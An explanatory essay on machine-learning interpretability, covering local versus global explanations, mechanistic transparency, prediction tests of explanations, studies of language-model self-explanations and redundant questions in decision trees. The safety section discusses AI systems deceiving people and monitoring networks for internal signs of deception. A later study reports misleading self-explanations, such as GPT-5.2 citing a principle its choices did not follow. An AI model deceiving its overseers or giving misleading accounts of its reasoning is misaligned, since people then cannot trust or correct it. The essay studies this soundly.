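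The explanation won't help an applicant on another part of the map, whose neighbours are different people. But with only two facts about each person, the bank could calculate the answer for every point and colour the map to show it, so that anyone could look up the answer for any applicant. That makes k-nearest neighbours on two-dimensional input a better candidate for general understanding than its place on the commenter's second list suggests. If there are too many facts to map, the bank can still give the applicant the three neighbours' records.

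Calderon and Reichart describe neural networks that also use this method. Developers replace the network's last step with k-nearest neighbours, so its answer comes with a list of similar training examples. The list is less informative than it was on the bank's map because the network measures similarity using numbers it computed itself, so you can see which examples it treated as similar without knowing why.

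### Do most papers explain single answers?

Filan said in 2020 that most interpretability work is about particular inputs, and the count closest to that date supports him. Nauta and colleagues found 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve large computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020, and they report that most of these methods explain single predictions.

Calderon and Reichart counted more recent work, but only on models that handle text. They collected 14,676 papers, had a language model pick out the relevant ones, and were left with 2,009 from 2015 to 2024. The language model also labelled each paper as local or global, and when one of them checked 100 papers by hand, over 90% of the model's labels were correct. In language processing, 57.3% of papers were local. In other fields the average was 61.7%, ranging from 25% in neuroscience to 66.5% in healthcare.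 They think this reflects what people need, since a doctor has to make a decision about one patient, while a neuroscientist compares a language model with the brain to learn something general.

Research on how people in healthcare use explanations fits this account. Of the 82 user studies in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), 50 were about explanations that help someone make a decision.

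So "most" was right, but in language processing the majority was modest, and it may since have disappeared in some places. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences by topic, but did not record whether each paper was local or global. About 18% of the papers were mainly about feature attribution, the family of methods that score each part of an input, as LIME does. About 19% were about mechanistic interpretability, which Calderon and Reichart class as global. Between the first and second years counted, the mechanistic share rose from 18% to 23% at NeurIPS, from 8% to 17% at ICML and from 20% to 30% at ICLR. The largest group, at 31%, studied the concepts that models use, which can be local or global work.

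People who apply these methods seem to have changed less. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods in a project. About 71% had used feature attribution and 12% had used mechanistic interpretability, though the sample is small and mostly academic.

It isn't clear that users miss much when they get only local explanations. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports mixed results from experiments that added a global explanation. In some, the addition helped people understand the model and kept them from trusting it too much, but in others it gave them more to read without improving their work. The studies that found a benefit involved predictions that are hard to check, such as the risk that someone will reoffend. The global explanation added little when people could check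 the model's answer against the text in front of them.

### Mechanistic transparency and the 2025 definition

Filan wanted an understanding that is global and also covers what happens inside the system. He was using the term "mechanistic transparency" by June 2018, when his research group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), announced an essay of his in *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (2018). In the 2020 exchange, he accepted the commenter's description of this goal as understanding a program's internal structure and how it behaves on arbitrary inputs.

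A system's users can meet one of these two requirements without the other. The multiplying model could be a program that multiplies directly, or one that squares the sum of the two numbers, subtracts the square of their difference, and divides by 4. For (2, 3), the second program computes (25 − 1) / 4 = 6, and the two programs agree on every other input. "It returns the product" is a perfect global explanation of what the second program does, but it doesn't explain how the program does it.

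| | One input, (2, 3) | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | A small rise in *x*₁ raises the answer three times as much | The answer is the product of the two numbers |
| Internal steps | The program took 1 from 25 and divided by 4 | The program subtracts the square of the difference from the square of the sum, then divides by 4 |

Filan's mechanistic transparency belongs in the bottom right. LIME belongs in the top left.

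Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer a definition that covers the whole bottom row. For them, mechanistic interpretability means producing explanations of neural networks that meet four conditions:

- Model-level: the explanation is about the network itself, without the software around it that picks words or runs searches. They therefore class reading a chain of thought, the reasoning steps that a language model writes out before its final answer, as an explanation of the larger system.
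- Ontic: it refers to things that really exist in the network, and not to convenient fictions that merely help people predict it.
- Causal-mechanistic: it follows the process from cause to effect, step by step, without gaps.
- Falsifiable: an experiment could show it to be wrong.

The four conditions require the explanation to match the network's intermediate results at each layer, as well as its final answers. "It multiplies directly" would fail this test for the second program. But the conditions don't mention arbitrary inputs, and they explicitly allow a researcher to choose part of the range of possible inputs and explain the network's behaviour there. A very small part seems to qualify, even a single prompt (the text someone gives a language model to respond to). Sharkey and colleagues are similarly flexible. They count knowledge of a network's mechanisms as understanding if it lets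 you predict the network's behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or if it lets you achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling the network better.

Attribution graphs, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2025, are an example of internal analysis confined to one prompt. The researchers first train a more readable stand-in for parts of a language model, made up of features, units that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a mention of Texas. They give the model a prompt, record which features become active, and calculate how much each one contributed to later features and to the next word. They then remove the weak connections, which leaves a diagram of how the model got from this prompt to this word. To test the diagram, they suppress a feature in the original model and see whether the answer changes as the diagram predicts.

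The calculation relies on a simplification much like the one at (2, 3). Language models use attention to set how much information each word takes from the words before it. Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the prompt. The researchers hold one of them fixed at its value on that prompt, so that the contributions add up. On another prompt the fixed quantities would be different, and the diagram might be too. Finding the same features in the same roles across many prompts would be some evidence of a general mechanism, but the researchers have to draw the other diagrams to check.

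### Why did you move your queen?

The commenter in the 2020 exchange used a chess game to argue that understanding a mechanism may be less useful than it sounds. A person playing against a minimax program moves her queen into enemy territory halfway through the game. When asked whether she can see a route to checkmate, she says no, she just wanted to be more aggressive, and she plans to bring her bishop in next and try to force a win from there. The program then moves a rook. Its explanation is that it analysed 918,912 moves and countermoves, and this move had the smallest possible loss according to its scoring system. The commenter asked which answer is more help in finding the player's mistakes.

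Filan thought it depended on the kind of mistake. The person's answer is more likely to reveal a specific mistake in her chess. A coach who hears about the bishop can point out that a pawn is blocking it, or that the queen will be in danger before the bishop arrives. The program's answer contains no such detail for the coach to check, because it would be much the same for any move on any board.

But Filan said that because the program's answer is so general, it applies better to other positions and is easier to analyse mathematically. It is also less likely to be made up after the fact, and it suggests how to improve the program directly, by making it look further ahead. If the program considers only its own move and the opponent's reply, you can predict without watching it play that it will fall into traps that take more moves to close. Filan concluded that the person's answer is better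 for revealing "chess mistakes" and the program's for revealing "cognitive mistakes".

Both players were explaining a single move. The program's explanation also covers every other move, but only because its whole method fits into a sentence. There is no such sentence for a neural network that plays chess, so the example shows what mechanistic transparency would be good for if we had it, but not whether we can get it.

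### Which kind of explanation is better for safety?

The commenter was mainly worried about AI systems deceiving people, and suspected the most likely cause would be an input unlike anything in training that made the system behave strangely. Explanations of particular answers would let people detect such cases as they came up. General understanding might help too, but the commenter expected a full description of an advanced AI to be so long and complicated that developers would struggle to tell whether it implied deception. The commenter also quoted a prediction by Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, that an AI trained only to be capable would have too many interacting parts for any team of people to understand.

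Filan was thinking of the time before release, when developers don't yet know what situations the system will encounter and can't simulate them all. A local explanation doesn't help with an input nobody has thought of. As for complexity, he thought developers might be able to steer training towards structurally simpler systems, since hardly anyone had tried. He also pointed out that they need to understand only the systems they build.

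There are examples in favour of both approaches. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. An explanation of a single answer could expose this if it highlighted the fingers. Filan's example was a network that will call a whale a great white shark if someone adds a picture of a baseball to the whale's fin. Researchers discovered this by studying what the network had learned, and they would have been very unlikely to find it by explaining answers to ordinary photographs of whales.

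The commenter's approach depends on someone checking the relevant answer in time. A bank can delay a refusal for a day while a clerk reads the explanation. A chatbot gives too many answers for people to read an explanation of each, and a system that acts on its own may do damage before anyone asks why.

Filan's approach requires something inside the network that people can understand. The evidence on this is mixed. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned to add numbers the way hours add up on a clock. Researchers eventually worked out its general method, which was nothing like carrying digits. But in larger networks, single units often respond to several unrelated things, and there is no obvious way to divide the network into parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the field depends on a conjecture that most of what matters in such networks is understandable to humans. They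 leave arguing for that conjecture to later work.

The two approaches can also work together. Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring AI systems for internal signs of dangerous behaviour as one of the field's goals. If researchers knew what deception looked like inside a network, software could check for it each time the network answered, and nobody would have to read a million explanations. This would catch unusual inputs as they arrived, as the commenter wanted. But the researchers would have to know that the sign still meant deception on inputs they had never tested, which would require at least some of the general understanding Filan was asking for.

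## Testing whether an explanation helps someone predict

Filan and the commenter disagreed about which explanations would help people anticipate what an AI system does. Researchers can test part of this by giving people an explanation and checking whether they predict the system's answers better than they did without it. If the bank wanted to test its refusal letters this way, it would recruit observers and follow these steps:

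1. Show an observer one application and the network's decision.
2. Change some of the details. Researchers call the changed version a counterfactual.
3. Ask the observer what the network will decide about the changed application.
4. Hand over the letter explaining the original decision, and ask again.
5. Run the network on the changed application and mark both predictions.

Suppose a letter gives a missed payment as the reason the network refused an application. An observer who believes the letter should predict approval for a copy of the application without the missed payment, and another refusal for a copy with a higher income and the missed payment still on it. If the network does the opposite in both cases, the letter has led her to two wrong predictions. The bank would repeat this test with many applications and compare how often observers were right with and without the letters.

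Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed tasks of this kind in 2017. In the simplest, people see an input and an explanation, then predict the model's answer to that input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, pointed out that this is often trivial because the explanation reveals the answer. LIME's output, for instance, includes the probability the model assigned. Asking about a changed input avoids the problem, since the explanation covers only the original.

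### Why observers must also predict without the explanation

If 80 of 100 changed applications get the same decision as the original, an observer who always predicts "no change" will be right 80% of the time without reading a letter. If the bank reports only that observers who read the letters scored 80%, nobody can tell whether the letters helped them predict.

Observers can also predict a model's answers by knowing the subject. If a model that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable is usually right, you can predict its answer by reading the review yourself. Hase and Bansal blocked both shortcuts by choosing cases so that the model was wrong as often as it was right, and by changing inputs so that the model's answer stayed the same for half of them. Accuracy on such a set doesn't measure how often people would be right in ordinary use, but a rise in accuracy is easier to credit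 to the explanations.

### Choosing the changed inputs

A badly chosen set of changes can spoil the test even with this comparison. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this has happened. Some researchers change only one fact at a time, which can't show whether an explanation captures how facts combine. If the bank's network counts a missed payment against an applicant unless income is high, the observer has to predict decisions on applications in which both facts have changed.

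Other researchers insert random words or let a language model rewrite the input freely, and end up with cases that make no sense, such as medically impossible patients. One of the film reviews that Hase and Bansal altered by program reads "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two." They defended using such sentences by arguing that the model will respond to them somehow, and they wanted to cover everything it might do. That is reasonable when looking for strange behaviour, but less useful for testing whether explanations help with ordinary inputs.

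A change can also be so large that the observer needs facts that aren't in the explanation. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from earlier work, a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains this by comparing their weights. The observer must then predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. She may fully understand the explanation and still not know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

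Mayne and colleagues dealt with these problems by using real records. For each patient or employee, they looked for another in the same dataset who differed in at most two facts. When they tested one model on pairs that differed in up to three or five facts, its explanations helped less, as you would expect, since each explanation was about a single answer.

### Two experiments with people

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people predict a model's output better when they can see how the model works. The study ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side, most of them with a model's help. Some had a model that used two facts about each apartment, and others had one that used eight. Within each group,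 some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The two models gave the same rounded prices for the ten ordinary apartments in the test, so only the presentation differed.

The short formula was $350,000 per bathroom, plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000. An apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet came to $840,000. People guessed each prediction before seeing it. Those who could see the short formula missed by $132,000 on average, while every other group missed by more than $200,000. The formula clearly helped, but many people can't have done the arithmetic, because doing it would have brought them within $50,000 of the rounded figure.

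Predicting the model more accurately didn't help people use it better. On ordinary apartments, people with the short formula followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-fact model as a black box, even though following it would have improved their estimates. The researchers also invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The short formula prices it at about $1.5 million, which is far too high, because it weights bathrooms so heavily. People who could see a formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

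A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American median, gave much the same results. In a third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they met the model, and seeing the formula no longer did any harm. The last experiment, with 800 people, warned some of them about the odd mix of bedrooms and bathrooms, and the harm again disappeared among those who were warned. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people looking at a formula had too many numbers in front of them and overlooked the bathrooms. The results fit that explanation, but all four experiments used one kind of formula for one kind of decision.

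Hase and Bansal studied which explanation methods help people predict a neural network's output. They tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took a second test, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 predictions. The study used two datasets, one of film reviews and one of personal records from which a model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

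About half of the predictions were about changed inputs. For the rest, students studied 16 examples of the model's answers, predicted its answers to new cases, studied the same 16 again with explanations, and made their predictions again. Each test used one of five kinds of explanation: LIME; Anchor, which gives a short rule that nearly guarantees the model's answer; a similar known case; a series of small edits that eventually reverses the answer; or a combination of these. The table shows how many percentage points students' accuracy changed after they saw the explanations. The last two columns cover the same predictions as the first two, grouped differently.

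| Explanation | Film reviews | Personal records | New inputs | Changed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Similar case | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Series of edits | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Combination | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these figures are clearly above zero: LIME on personal records, with a margin of error of 8.8 points, and similar cases on changed inputs, with a margin of 8.6. Even those could be due to luck, because the table contains twenty comparisons, and about one in twenty would pass the usual threshold by chance if no explanation helped. The margins are also wide enough that the test may have missed benefits from some of the other methods.

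In one case where the explanation failed, the model had judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be favourable, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the reason. The changed review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and altered a few other words, and the model judged it unfavourable. Anchor's rule may have been right about reviews containing "bittersweet", but it didn't help students predict the verdict on a review without that word. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 predictions for this review were correct.

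The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system reached its answer. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions, and the combined explanation was among the best rated although it didn't clearly help. If a bank asked applicants whether its letters were helpful, they could easily say yes even if the letters didn't help them predict anything.

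### Normalised simulatability gain

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers began to use software as the observer. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes programs trained to make the predictions, and compares them with the students in Hase and Bansal's study and with other volunteers. The programs did better with explanations that people could use than with those they couldn't.

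By 2026 the observers were often language models, and so were the systems under test. You can ask a language model to explain its own answer in ordinary prose, and Mayne and colleagues wanted to know whether these self-explanations tell an observer anything true about how the model decides. They preferred the prediction test to experiments that plant a hint in a question and check whether the model admits using it, since newer models fall for hints less often. Their measure is called normalised simulatability gain:

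gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

Suppose observers are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them. The gain is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. Out of 100 predictions, the observers now get 21 wrong instead of 30, so the explanations removed 30% of the errors. Dividing by the original error rate makes it easier to compare hard and easy tests. Observers who go from 90% to 93% also have a gain of 0.30. If explanations lower accuracy from 70% to 64%, the gain is −0.20.

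The formula becomes unreliable when observers are nearly always right to begin with, because a few lucky predictions then make a large difference. A perfect score of 1 may also be impossible, because some language models answer the same question differently on different occasions, and no explanation can reveal which answer will come up. For Qwen3-32B, Mayne and colleagues calculated that an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would score only 0.78, compared with 0.36 for the model's explanations.

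They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of original and changed questions. The questions came from seven datasets and included whether a patient had heart disease and whether an employee would soon leave. Five language models, four of them among the 18, acted as observers. All 18 models had positive gains, from 11% to 37%. For GPT-5.2, the observers' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a gain of about 35%.

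The gains varied widely by topic, averaging 43% on questions about diabetes but only 6% on moral dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit. On the dilemmas, some models' explanations made observers' predictions worse, with a gain of −30% for Gemma 3 12B.

Any sensible explanation might help, whoever wrote it. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The gain was higher with self-explanations in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. In the GPT-5 family, it was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with explanations from other families.

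Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have information about themselves that an outsider can't work out from their answers. That seems fair, since the difference appeared in every model family. But explanations from other models provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Observers apparently learned mostly how a model that gave this answer would probably reason, which another model could also explain.

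Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found something similar in June with questions about short passages of text. They gave an observer, again a language model, the reasoning that a model called Llama 3 had written before answering. With this reasoning, the observer was 24 points more accurate at predicting Llama's answers to other questions about the passage. It was also 18 points more accurate at predicting different models' answers, which means that much of the improvement came from information about the passage.

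The form of the explanation also mattered. Accuracy rose by 10 to 17 points, depending on the model, when a separate method picked out the sentence that had most influenced an answer, but hardly changed when the method picked out only the most influential word.

Mayne and colleagues also counted the explanations after which all five observers predicted wrongly. These made up between 5% and 15% of the total, with the smallest models at the top of that range and the leading ones at around 7%. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, which would kill four men, rather than swerve, which would kill four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, which would again kill the men.

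Mayne and colleagues call such explanations "highly misleading". The label fits the example but may not fit every explanation in the count, which can include cases where no observer was right before reading the explanation. Some of those cases may have been hard to predict anyway.

### Do people gain as much as language models?

Mayne and colleagues used language models as observers, with no humans, so their figures measure how much the explanations help language models predict. The benefit varied a good deal between models. With explanations, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 65% to 77%, while Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 79% to 84%.

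*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) tested this with people. The study used 50 yes-or-no questions that GPT-4 had answered, which call for some general knowledge and a little reasoning, like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Hong and Roth wrote seven changed versions of each question, using a different method for each version. Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to the changed questions, first without its explanations and then with them.

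The explanations raised the volunteers' accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%. By the formula above, that is a gain of 0.020 / 0.386, or about 5%. But they made the volunteers feel much surer of their predictions, raising their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Language models acting as observers in the same study improved far more, by about 15 points for strong models and 30 for weak ones. Some of this difference may come from the scoring, because the language models could decline to guess and the volunteers could not. The language models' averages also cover explanations by three models, not just GPT-4. But on the questions that people answered, a language model's prediction matched the human one only about 60% of the time, when random guessing would match 50% of the time, so it would be hard to defend using one in place of the other here.

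The result also depended on how the questions were changed. Volunteers improved by six points when the change added relevant background facts, and by four when it replaced a key term with a related one. When language models wrote the changed questions, volunteers improved by at most one point, and in one set they got slightly worse. A researcher using only that set would have concluded that explanations don't help.

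The volunteers' notes suggest why some explanations failed. People did well when the explanation stated a rule they could apply directly to the new question, and badly when it contained a persuasive detail irrelevant to the new answer. One volunteer read an explanation comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of how an explanation can lead someone away from a correct prediction.

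This study had 28 volunteers, used one model and found small differences, so it can't settle how much people gain from explanations. Its 5% also isn't directly comparable with the 11% to 37% that Mayne and colleagues found, because the tasks were different. Still, anyone who says an explanation helps users should test it on users, and the evidence from language models can't replace that test.

### Wrong accounts that pass and true ones that fail

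An observer can predict well from a wrong account. Suppose the bank's network uses only income, but the bank's refusal letters give renting as the reason. If nine in ten renters have low incomes and nine in ten owners have high ones, an observer who believes the letters will predict about nine in ten decisions correctly, which may well be more than she did without them. But an applicant who buys a flat because of the letter, without earning more, will be refused again.

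The bank could expose these letters by changing only the income in some applications and only the housing in others. Real records alone may contain too few cases that separate the two explanations. This is a good reason to include some single changes, even though Mayne and colleagues are right that such changes don't test combinations.

If a false account of a system's inner steps always predicts the right answer, no test input can show that it is false. The account "it multiplies directly" always predicts the right answer for both of the multiplication programs described earlier. This is why Barbiero and colleagues treat prediction as necessary but not enough.

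But a true account can fail the test because nobody can use it. A complete list of a network's parameters is one example, and even eight numbers may be too many. In the apartment study, people who could see the eight-fact formula missed the model's predictions by $261,000 on average, compared with $239,000 for people who had the same model as a black box. The formula was correct, and a person with a calculator and enough time could have used it to reproduce the predictions. Mayne and colleagues found a similar pattern in text from the Qwen models. Explanations averaging 135 words helped observers more than chains of thought averaging 722 words, perhaps because the relevant facts were harder to find in the longer text.

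A low score may mean that the explanation is false, that it is true but too long, or that it leaves out whatever changed. To find out which, you could give observers more time, or give the same explanation to an expert or a computer. If they predict well, the explanation contained the information but the original observers couldn't extract it.

### Running the test on an exam candidate

The test can also be used on a person. For example, the student who answered 95 to 36 + 59 and wrote, "6 plus 9 is 15, carry the 1," does a set of similar sums before any teachers see her work. She isn't told which are right, so that she doesn't learn from the corrections. The teachers then see the original sum and her answer, and predict her answers to the other sums. Then they read her working and predict again.

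The sums need to be chosen as carefully as the bank's changed applications. If she gets nearly all of them right, the teachers can predict her answers by doing the addition themselves, and her working can't help them much. The set should therefore include plenty that she gets wrong, although predicting a pupil's particular mistakes is harder. Long division would be too large a change, because her line about carrying doesn't show whether she can divide. If the teachers predict 60% of her answers without the working and 70% with it, the gain is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25.

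The experiment would need many students, because one isn't enough to show whether written working helps teachers in general. It would also need to check whether the teachers improved merely because they had a second look. Half of them could receive the working of another student who also wrote 95, just as Mayne and colleagues swapped explanations between models. If the classmate's working helps them just as much, the teachers have learned something about how children add, but nothing specific to the original student.

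## Judging a large decision tree

The large decision tree was the other disputed item in the 2020 exchange. The commenter there listed it as interpretable but not necessarily mechanistically transparent, whereas a commenter on *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* called large trees uninterpretable. Part of the disagreement comes from whether you count everything in the tree or only the tests it applies to one input.

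Suppose the bank replaces its neural network with a decision tree that asks every applicant 20 yes-or-no questions. Each question doubles the number of possible routes, so a full tree has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, endpoints, called leaves, and almost as many questions. A clerk who read one question every five seconds would need about two months, reading day and night, to finish the tree. But the clerk could process one applicant in under two minutes, because each applicant answers only the 20 questions on a single path.

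Lipton noticed this in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. A tree can grow very large while the work needed for one answer stays small, so simulatability could refer to either. The other senses of "interpretable" also give different results for the 20-question tree:

| Sense of "interpretable" | Does the tree meet it? |
|---|---|
| A person can work out one answer in reasonable time | Yes |
| A person can take in the whole procedure in reasonable time | No |
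| Each part has a plain meaning | Yes, if the questions are about things like income |
| One answer comes with a faithful explanation | Yes, though it may be longer than necessary |
| Someone knows how the tree behaves on arbitrary inputs | Usually not |

People who call trees interpretable often mean that each single answer is easy to explain. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017) argues that this is so because each classification depends on a fairly short sequence of decisions based directly on the input. It also warns that the lower parts of a tree tend to fit chance patterns in the data, since only a small fraction of the training examples reach them. If the bank has records of a million borrowers and every question splits them evenly, about one borrower is left at each leaf after 20 questions. The path would then faithfully explain why the tree refused a loan,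 even if the only evidence for refusing was one earlier borrower who defaulted through bad luck.

A path also supports only some predictions. If the applicant changes a fact that her path doesn't test, the decision will stay the same. If she changes the result of one of its tests, she moves to another branch, and her old path doesn't show where that branch leads. She probably cares most about changes of the second kind, and she needs more of the tree to predict their effects.

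### Depth, size and simple rules

A deep tree can still be easy to understand as a whole. A bank that refuses anyone with at least one of 20 warning signs could use a tree that checks for the signs one at a time and rejects the applicant at the first one found. The tree would be 20 levels deep but have only 21 leaves, and a person could learn it from one sentence.

The number of leaves doesn't determine whether a tree is interpretable either. A tree that reports whether an applicant answered yes to an even or odd number of 20 questions needs all 1,048,576 leaves, because changing any one answer always changes the result. But you can predict every result if you know the rule. A program that grows a tree from loan records is unlikely to produce one with such a rule behind it, which is why the last row of the table reads "usually not".

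Räz studies the easy end of this range, asking why linear models and decision trees are easy to understand and how two more general kinds of model keep some of that ease. Generalised additive models add up a separate curve for each input, while MARS joins straight-line pieces at chosen points. He concludes that models become interpretable in different ways, but that in a particular case we can say clearly what their interpretability consists of.

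Much of a decision tree's interpretability comes from being able to ignore the inputs that a given decision doesn't use. A linear model with 200 inputs uses all of them for every applicant, while the 20-question tree uses at most 20. This advantage shrinks as paths get longer, and it depends on whether the questions on a path were needed.

### A path can list facts that don't matter

Suppose the bank changes its policy. It now approves anyone with a guarantor, and also anyone who earns more than $2,000 a month and has a clean payment record. If A is the income, B the guarantor and C the clean record, the rule is "B, or both A and C". A tree that asks about income first has five paths:

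| Earns more than $2,000 (A)? | Has a guarantor (B)? | Clean record (C)? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Not asked | Approve |
| Yes | No | Yes | Approve |
| Yes | No | No | Refuse |
| No | Yes | Not asked | Approve |
| No | No | Not asked | Refuse |

An applicant with a good income and a guarantor follows the first path, which accurately records the tests applied to her application. But if the bank sends her the path as its reason for approving the loan, she will probably think her income helped. She might then decide not to reapply after losing her job, although the guarantor alone would be enough.

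Asking about the guarantor first would fix this path but cause the same problem on another. An applicant with no guarantor, a good income and a missed payment would answer all three questions and be refused, even though a missed payment without a guarantor is enough for a refusal whatever her income. Starting with the payment record doesn't help either. Every tree for this rule has at least one path with an unnecessary question.

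Researchers call a set of facts a sufficient reason if it guarantees the answer whatever the other facts are, and if no fact in it can be dropped without losing that guarantee. Having a guarantor is a sufficient reason for the applicant's approval. Her full path isn't one, because it includes facts that could be dropped.

*On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) proves that a path can be longer than a sufficient reason by any amount. A proof in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) applies to the bank with 20 warning signs. An applicant who has only the last sign answers no 19 times and then yes. That yes is a sufficient reason for refusing her, so the other 19 answers are unnecessary. Reordering the questions only changes which applicant this happens to.

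The problem also appears in very small trees. In the 2020 paper, Izza and colleagues grew a tree from a well-known teaching example about whether someone will play tennis. The path for a humid, overcast day includes both conditions, but the tree predicts tennis on every overcast day, whatever the humidity.

### How common are unnecessary questions?

To find out, they grew trees from 80 public datasets with two programs. One, IAI, is a commercial product designed to grow interpretable trees, and they limited it to six questions per path. The other, ITI, had no such limit. On average, 32.1% of the paths in IAI's trees and 46.9% of those in ITI's contained at least one unnecessary question. The results varied greatly, as these four datasets show:

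| Dataset | Program | Longest path | Number of paths | Accuracy | Paths with an unnecessary question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | IAI | 6 | 23 | 73% | 73% |
| Lending | ITI | 14 | 254 | 65% | 69% |
| Bank customers | IAI | 6 | 57 | 88% | 5% |
| Bank customers | ITI | 19 | 734 | 86% | 69% |
| Spam | IAI | 6 | 32 | 75% | 37% |
| Spam | ITI | 15 | 72 | 91% | 76% |
| Letters of the alphabet | IAI | 6 | 64 | 58% | 1% |
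| Letters of the alphabet | ITI | 46 | 2,429 | 68% | 6% |

IAI's tree for letters is full, with all 64 paths that six questions allow, but ITI's trees are far from full. ITI's tree for bank customers has 734 paths, while a full tree 19 questions deep would have more than half a million. The larger tree was less accurate than the smaller one on two of the four datasets, so a bank may not need a big tree to get good predictions.

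Paths in larger trees aren't reliably more likely to contain unnecessary questions. The tree for letters has 2,429 paths, and few of them contain an unnecessary question, while most paths in the 23-path lending tree do. On the lending paths that do, about a quarter of the questions were unnecessary.

The problem occurs even in trees that researchers have made as small as possible. In the 2022 paper, Izza and colleagues examined published examples of such trees and found that 55% to 75% of the paths had unnecessary questions. They also found such questions in most of the example trees they took from textbooks and surveys.

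They conclude that decision trees shouldn't count as interpretable if "interpretable" means having short explanations. That condition matters because a path with one unnecessary question is almost as easy to read as a path without it, and a clerk checking that the bank followed its procedure needs to see every question the tree asked. But the applicant wants to know what her approval depended on, so the unnecessary question is a fault for her because it may lead her to a false conclusion about her income.

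### The cost of finding a shorter reason

A computer can remove the unnecessary questions. It starts with the facts on the path and tries leaving out each in turn. If the remaining facts still rule out every path to the opposite decision, the omitted fact wasn't needed.

Both paths to a refusal require an applicant to have no guarantor. The applicant with a good income and a guarantor therefore can't be refused, whatever her income, so the computer drops her income. If it also dropped the guarantor, she could be refused, so it keeps that. Izza and colleagues found that removing the unnecessary questions from a whole tree took 0.06 seconds on average for IAI's trees and 0.29 seconds for ITI's.

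The result contains nothing unnecessary, but it might not be the shortest reason available. For example, an applicant might have a good income, a guarantor and a clean record. If the computer starts with all three facts and checks the guarantor first, it will drop that fact, because the other two guarantee approval. It then can't drop either of those, so the applicant gets a reason with two facts when the guarantor alone would have been enough.

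Finding the shortest reason is much harder. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that the problem is NP-hard for decision trees. No method can therefore solve it quickly for every large tree unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve (P = NP), which most computer scientists doubt. The same paper proves that the problem is easy for perceptrons, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold. For networks with several layers, it proves that the problem belongs to a class that researchers believe is harder still. By this measure, a tree is harder to explain than a simple linear model and easier than a neural network.

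The bank could settle for a reason that holds in, say, 95% of cases, counting all the possible values of the other facts, but this is no easier. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that, unless P = NP, there is no quick general method for finding the shortest such reason, or even one from which no facts can be removed without losing the guarantee. The second result surprised the researchers, because finding a reason of that kind is easy when it must hold in every case. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) shows that even getting close to the shortest length is hard, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

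Some restrictions on the tree make the task manageable again. One is monotonicity, as when a lender requires that an extra missed payment never improve an applicant's chances. For monotone trees, a computer can quickly find a 95% reason with no unnecessary parts.

These proofs are about the worst cases as trees get ever larger. If a decision involves only 20 yes-or-no facts, a computer can try all 1,048,576 combinations of them, but it can't try every combination of hundreds of facts.

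### How people cope with larger trees

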